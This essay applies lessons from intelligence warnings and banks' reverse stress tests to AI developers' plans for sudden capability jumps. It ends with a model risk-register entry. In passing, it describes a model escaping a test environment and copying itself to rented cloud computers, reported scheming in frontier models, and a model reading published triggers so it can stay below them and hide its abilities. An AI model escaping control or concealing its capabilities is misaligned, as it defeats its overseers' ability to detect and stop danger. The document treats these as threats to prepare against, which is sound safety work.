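If calling up the reserves costs $100 million and being ready for an attack saves $10 billion, the country should respond to every warning, because each response saves about $830 million on average. The intelligence chief has different incentives, because he will probably be wrong about six times in a decade and may lose his job before he is right. Israel faced a similar problem in May 1973, when it made costly preparations for an Egyptian attack that didn't come. The head of military intelligence had thought war unlikely, and because he seemed to have been right, his opinion carried more weight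 in October.

An enemy can also produce false alarms on purpose. Egypt held repeated exercises near the canal so that its preparations for the real attack would look like another exercise. Even a correct alarm may look false afterwards if the enemy sees the defenders getting ready and calls off the attack.

*Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), by the political scientist Richard Betts, argues that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence about an enemy's intentions is usually ambiguous, and busy leaders interpret it in light of what they already believe. Each remedy has drawbacks. If analysts warn more readily, leaders stop listening, and if leaders always assume the worst, they waste money and may provoke the war they fear. Appointing a devil's advocate can become a ritual. Betts also thinks the people who receive intelligence are more often at fault than those who collect it. Langan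 Riekhof and Lin similarly complain that focusing on failed warnings lets policymakers avoid blame for failing to prepare.

Betts is persuasive about failures in general, but his argument doesn't excuse any particular one. In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart counts 23 occasions on which the CIA or the FBI might have disrupted the September 11 plot, and blames the agencies' failure to adapt after the Cold War. Warnings sometimes succeed. In 1942, six months after Pearl Harbor, American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant the island of Midway. They had the garrison broadcast a false report that it was short of fresh water, and soon intercepted a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. Kimmel's successor, Admiral Chester Nimitz, trusted the result and sent his carriers to wait near the island, where they sank four Japanese carriers.

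Nimitz had a precise warning that he could test, which most leaders don't get. If some warnings will always fail, countries also need defences that don't depend on warning. In late September 1973 the general in charge of Israel's northern border worried that he had too few tanks on the Golan Heights, facing Syria. Military intelligence still thought war was unlikely, but Defence Minister Moshe Dayan agreed to send more. By 6 October Israel had increased its force there from about 70 tanks to 177. Syria attacked with about 1,400, and the Israeli tanks barely held on until the reserves arrived.

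## What AI developers could take from these methods

Dayan had spare tanks and the authority to move them, and he sent more to the Golan Heights without waiting for his intelligence chiefs to agree that war was coming. An AI developer whose new model is far ahead of the trend similarly needs spare resources and the authority to use them before its experts agree on the danger. The table compares developers' published policies with the methods of corporate foresight and defence planning.

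| Task | Developers' safety policies | Corporate wild-card methods | Defence methods | Furthest ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining the event | Short lists of dangers; no described process for finding new ones | Workshops, outsiders and fiction | Working back from the event; testing a plan's assumptions | Corporate and defence planners |
| Judging its likelihood | Rarely published | Expert ratings that nobody can check | Analysts ask how it could happen instead | Nobody |
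| Watching for signs | Repeated tests with alert thresholds | Scanning for weak signals | Signposts tied to assumptions | Developers, for dangers on their lists |
| Preparing a response | Safeguards for lower thresholds; often few details for the highest | General resilience and improvisation | Hedging actions, reserves and exercises | Defence planners |
| Forcing a decision | Published thresholds that require safeguards or a halt | Managers decide whether to act | Commanders decide whether to act | Developers |

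Developers have an advantage in watching for warning signs because they can test a new model whenever they like, whereas Israeli analysts could only estimate what Hamas was able to do. Developers have a larger advantage in forcing a decision. A manager who reads a wild-card scenario can carry on as before, but nine of twelve developers' policies had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development, according to a METR finding cited in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

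Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, compare developers' tests to tripwires, because a company can decide who will act and how without predicting when they will need to. But a tripwire only starts the response. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) proposes thresholds and planned safeguards for part of the first two phases of a four-phase emergency system, which leaves the rest of those phases and all of the last two to other plans.

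### One assumption, taken apart

RAND's assumption-based planning, a method for identifying what must be true for a plan to work, suits safety policies well. For example, any policy with an alert threshold depends on the assumption that progress between tests stays within the buffer, though no policy puts it in those words. This assumption is vulnerable, since Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend.

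Several signposts would show that the assumption was becoming less safe:

- An unfinished model, tested partway through training, beats the company's forecast by more than a month of normal progress.
- The tests become saturated.
- A new training method or a large rise in computing power makes the old trend a poor guide.
- A model gains an ability that usually comes shortly before a dangerous one.

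In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025) calls abilities of the last kind precursory capabilities and wants standards bodies to agree on a list of them. A model that can find serious software flaws but can't yet exploit them might be an example. Such a list would give earlier warning than a threshold for the full capability, but only for dangers that somebody has already broken down into component abilities. Pistillo also describes a gap that no list of precursors would have filled at the time. OpenAI's December 2023 framework didn't cover scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, and about a year later researchers were reporting signs of it in the company's models.

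The main hedge against a sudden jump in capability is to prepare safeguards before any model needs them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, has the company always define at least one risk tier beyond its models' current abilities, along with the safeguards for that tier. A big enough jump could skip that tier, but the company would still have more to build on than if it had defined tiers only up to the present level.

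Dewar's rule on timing determines when this work has to start. Suppose a training run lasts twelve weeks, the company tests the unfinished model after six, and the next tier of safeguards takes nine weeks to build. If staff wait for a bad test result before they start building, the safeguards will be ready three weeks after training ends. They could move the test to week three, or start building without waiting for a bad result.

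The assumption also needs an owner. The head of model testing is a natural choice, provided they can run a test early or widen the buffer without permission from the team that wants to release the model.

### Starting from the failure

An ordinary stress test starts with a shock, such as a fall in house prices, and works out how much a bank would lose. A reverse stress test works back from the bank's failure. Britain's bank supervisor is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England. Under the PRA's *Reverse Stress Testing* (2015), a rule for the firms it supervises, a bank must go through roughly these steps:

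1. Identify circumstances that would make its business plan unviable.
2. Assess how likely they are.
3. Compare the risk of failure with the amount of risk the bank is willing to take.
4. If the risk is unacceptably high, adopt measures to prevent or reduce it.
5. Record the test, and have senior management or the governing body review and approve it at least once a year, or more often if markets change substantially.

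The first step needs a definition of failure. The PRA's *Reverse stress testing* (2015), guidance that accompanies the rule, defines a bank's failure as the point when the market loses confidence in it and it can no longer do business, which may happen well before its money runs out. The wholesaler could also fail with cash in the bank if two spoiled deliveries made most shops switch to another supplier.

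An AI developer that copied this definition would look for events that drive away customers and investors, and would miss some of the harm to everyone else. It therefore needs a second definition of failure, such as "copies of our most capable model are running on computers we don't control, and we can't shut them down". The team then asks what would have to happen first. A thief might copy the weights, or the model might break out of a test environment and copy itself. Either is easier if the model is more capable than its tests showed, if the system that holds the weights can reach the internet, and if nobody who could stop the transfer hears about it in time. None of these conditions depends on whether the model is best at biology, hacking or finance.

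Mengesha and colleagues use a similar scenario to find gaps in government preparedness. In the scenario, an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers, and officials have to work out who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers they would need to stop it. Officials can answer these questions without knowing how likely the event is.

In its guidance, the PRA also tells banks to allow for the time they would have to react, and many plans would probably fail on this point. Suppose a limit on outgoing data means that copying the weights takes ten hours. An alarm goes off after six, and staff need another five to find somebody with the authority to cut the connection, so they are an hour too late. If the engineer on duty could cut it at once, the company would have four hours to spare. If the company instead halved the permitted speed, copying would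 take twenty hours, and the same alarm and response times would leave nine hours to spare.

Banks may also test how they would cope with the collapse of an important partner or another large firm. A developer could similarly test its response to a disaster caused by a rival's model, after which the government orders every company to stop running its most capable models within a day. The developer would have done nothing wrong, but it would still have to know how to shut down services that hospitals or power companies rely on.

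Developers have good reason to start from failure when the event has no precedent. Airlines and nuclear plants became safer largely by learning from accidents, and Stelling and colleagues point out that irreversible harm would remove that opportunity. But participants still have to imagine the paths to failure, and an annual approval can easily become a formality. Banks rarely publish their reverse stress tests, so outsiders have little evidence of how well the method works.

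### A stated tolerance and two linked indicators

The PRA's third step assumes that a firm knows how much risk it will accept. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found no AI developer that had stated this explicitly. Under American aviation rules, by contrast, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues would like regulators to set such limits for AI, and developers to publish their own in the meantime.

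They then link the tolerance to two things a company can measure. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and a key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as how often people get past them. In their invented example, a model that scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, needs a specified level of security to keep the chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1 per cent a year. If the company can't reach the required level of control, it has to pause development.

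Any two of the three quantities determine the third. Suppose a model without safeguards would create a 20 per cent chance of such damage in a year. To meet a tolerance of 1 per cent, the safeguards must remove 95 per cent of the risk. If a jump in capability raises the unprotected chance to 50 per cent, safeguards that still remove 95 per cent would leave a risk of 2.5 per cent. The company would know that it had exceeded its tolerance by 1.5 percentage points and that its safeguards must now remove 98 per cent of the risk.

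This works for dangers that have a chosen indicator. For other dangers, Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red-teaming, and they would let a developer leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. Under that rule, Anthropic's old reason for leaving persuasion out of its commitments, that it was "not yet sufficiently understood", would not be enough.

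The control indicators may be more useful than the risk indicators for an event with no precedent. For example, the time needed to stop every copy of a model is worth measuring whatever the model turns out to be good at. OpenAI's figure of 35 seconds for stopping a research model is one such indicator, although the company has not tied it to a stated tolerance.

The weak point is the calculation that links the indicators to the risk tolerance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* concedes that current methods can't rigorously show that a given level of control keeps the risk within that tolerance.

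### Models that produce a number

Campos and several colleagues at SaferAI have since tried to supply that arithmetic. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into parts, estimate the risk without AI, pick indicators such as benchmark scores, ask experts how a given score would change each part, and combine the answers in a computer simulation. The basic formula multiplies the number of attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success.

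A companion study applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that AI available at the time had raised the risk from seven of them. Nine experts gave estimates for one scenario, and they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The estimates are therefore least reliable for models far stronger than current ones, which are the kind a sudden jump in capability would produce. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

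Rare disasters are a particular problem for this method. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it leans towards familiar scenarios and probably understates the total damage when a few events cause most of it. They say such extremes should be modelled separately. Suppose 99 attacks in a hundred cost $1 million and the other costs $1 billion. The average is about $11 million, but a sample of twenty attacks has an 82 per cent chance of containing only small ones, which would suggest an average of $1 million. Murray and colleagues also warn that if tests understate what an AI model can do, every estimate that relies on those tests will be too low.

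Attackers change their methods too, which can quickly make a model built on past data obsolete, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025).

Anterola and colleagues decline to give a number for biological attacks because sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that nobody has observed how many people would try, how often they would succeed or how many would die. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) has the same problem, since nobody has yet observed the irreversible loss of control that it is meant to predict. It combines 13 measurements of a model's motives, harmful abilities and skill at evading monitors, which could reveal a danger that no single measurement would show.

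Many of these probabilities are invented, in the sense that nobody can test them. They can still show where two experts disagree, which is one reason Murray, Quarks and colleagues give for publishing theirs. Using such a probability to declare a model safe is much riskier.

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger based on speed alone, without estimating harm. A model would meet it by speeding up AI progress to at least five times the trend rate for at least three months. At that minimum, fifteen months of progress would happen in three, putting models twelve months ahead of the trend. Anthropic's doubled pace would have the same result after a year. The trigger doesn't depend on what the new abilities are, so it could cover dangers nobody has listed. But Mythos Preview, at about five months ahead, would not have met it, and a company would need three months of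 data to confirm that a model had. A register entry for a sudden jump needs a lower threshold and a shorter measurement period.

### What the Oxford report leaves open

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a February report from the University of Oxford, describes unsolved problems in risk management and deliberately offers no solutions. One is how to identify events "with no historical precedent" when incident databases mostly contain incidents that attracted public attention. The report attributes some problems to companies failing to apply methods that everyone accepts, but it classifies this one as a challenge to traditional risk management itself, so a developer couldn't solve it just by following existing standards more carefully.

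Some older techniques may help a little. Chemical engineers use hazard and operability studies, in which a team applies words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process to find ways it could go wrong. A developer could do the same with its release procedure and consider that the model might have more ability than forecast, staff might have less time than planned, or the monitors might raise no alarm. A team can prepare for all three without naming a particular area of risk. Ziosi and colleagues caution that engineers developed such techniques for systems with clear limits, and that they are harder to apply to general-purpose AI.

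The report is more definite about registers. Each one should record its scope, its assumptions, how the company identified each risk, and a dated version for every change. The dated versions would let an auditor see whether the company added a risk before or after the first incident. Ziosi and colleagues also find that companies often leave out the safety margins that the EU's Code of Practice requires. These margins should allow for later gains in a model's abilities, tests that understate those abilities, and safeguards that people get around.

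### A register entry for a jump of any kind

Mengesha and colleagues chose a varied set of scenarios and rated how useful government capabilities would be in each one, so that they could decide what to prepare without ranking events by likelihood. The ability to coordinate institutions came out near the top under most ways of setting priorities, while the ability to contain a model mattered in fewer cases but could be decisive. The ranking is tentative because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, none more than twice. The approach still suits a jump in an unknown field, because a company can prepare the actions that would help in almost any field.

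*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* suggests that each register entry include an owner, the risk before and after safeguards, both kinds of indicator and an action plan. The entry below adds a trigger and the authority to stop. The company is hypothetical and the figures are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A model, finished or still in training, is far more capable than the company forecast, in any field |
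| Trigger | More than three months ahead of the trend up to December 2026, either on a general index or on any group of related tests |
| Tests and buffer | Short tests every month and at set points in each large training run; buffer of five months of normal progress |
| Likelihood | No estimate by field; for planning reserves, assume one jump a year |
| Impact | Unknown; treat as severe until the search for dangers ends |
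| First hour | Pause the training run; cut the model's internet access; limit its use to the response team |
| Rest of the first day | Repeat the tests with fresh tasks; check the records of what the model has already done; warn the security team |
| If the fresh tests confirm the result | Tell the board and an outside evaluator the same day; begin a three-week search for dangerous uses outside the usual list |
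| Authority to stop | Any duty officer, alone, at any hour. After a confirmed result, only the chief executive and chief risk officer together can restart the work |
| Reserved capacity | 1 per cent of computing power; twelve trained staff on a rota; contracts with specialists in ten fields, including finance |
| Control indicator | In an unannounced drill, staff stop every copy of the model within five minutes |
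| Residual risk | A dangerous skill that no test covers; harm before the first test |
| Owner | Head of model testing, whose pay doesn't depend on release dates |
| Review date | 31 March 2027, then every quarter and after every confirmed alarm; if a review is late, no new large training run can start |

A jump too small to reach the three-month trigger stays within the buffer, if the company has judged the test error correctly. One month of usual progress between tests, up to three months of extra gain and one month of under-measurement add up to at most five months. Mythos Preview would have reached the trigger, but Claude Opus 4.7, about a month ahead of the trend, would not have.

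If the company has 40 groups of tests and each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any month, there will be at least one false alarm in about a third of months. Staff who went through a full emergency response to a false alarm four times a year would soon stop taking it seriously, so an unconfirmed result leads only to a one-day pause and a second test. If the second test also has a 1 per cent error rate and doesn't share the faults of the first, both would give a false alarm only about once in twenty years.

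The company keeps the old trend because comparing each model with the previous one can hide a large total rise, which Ziosi and colleagues liken to slowly boiling a frog. If progress settles at a faster pace, though, every new model will set off the alarm. The company should then redraw the trend at a review, and either test more often or widen the buffer, since each month will bring more progress.

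If the reserve costs $30 million a year and would prevent half of a $5 billion loss, it is worth having when the chance of that loss is above 1.2 per cent a year. Managers can decide without a precise probability by considering whether they could defend a figure below 1.2 per cent. A few years without a disaster wouldn't be enough to justify one. The reserved computers can be used for work that staff are able to interrupt. Trained people are harder to keep in reserve, because a company in a hurry will be tempted to move them to the next release.

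Competition makes long pauses harder than short ones. Four one-day pauses would take up about 1 per cent of the year, which few rivals could exploit. A three-week search takes more time, and Anterola and colleagues warn that a company with weaker triggers puts pressure on the others to weaken theirs. They propose a common minimum that outsiders can audit. Until one exists, a developer can at least write the entry and sign the contracts before its final training run begins. Campos and colleagues argue that there is less commercial pressure to compromise on safety before that point.

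Publishing the whole entry could help an attacker time a theft for a shift change or fake a test result to stop a rival's training. A model that had read the trigger would also know which scores to stay below to hide dangerous abilities. Stelling and colleagues list such concealment among the ways advanced AI could undermine risk management. The company could publish the trigger, the authority to stop, the deadlines and its drill results. It should keep the test tasks, the rota and the details of its detectors private, and show them to an outside evaluator who can confirm that they exist.

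Drills matter because one failed part can make a whole response fail. In some of Mengesha and colleagues' loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated had no substitute. If each of the 12 had a 90 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance of all 12 working would be only 28 per cent.

The bank-wrecking model could still go undetected under this entry. If its general score were ordinary and none of the 40 groups of tests covered finance, no alarm would go off and the three-week search would never begin. A reverse stress test that started from "several banks have failed, and our model planned the trades" would give the company a reason to add a group of finance tests.
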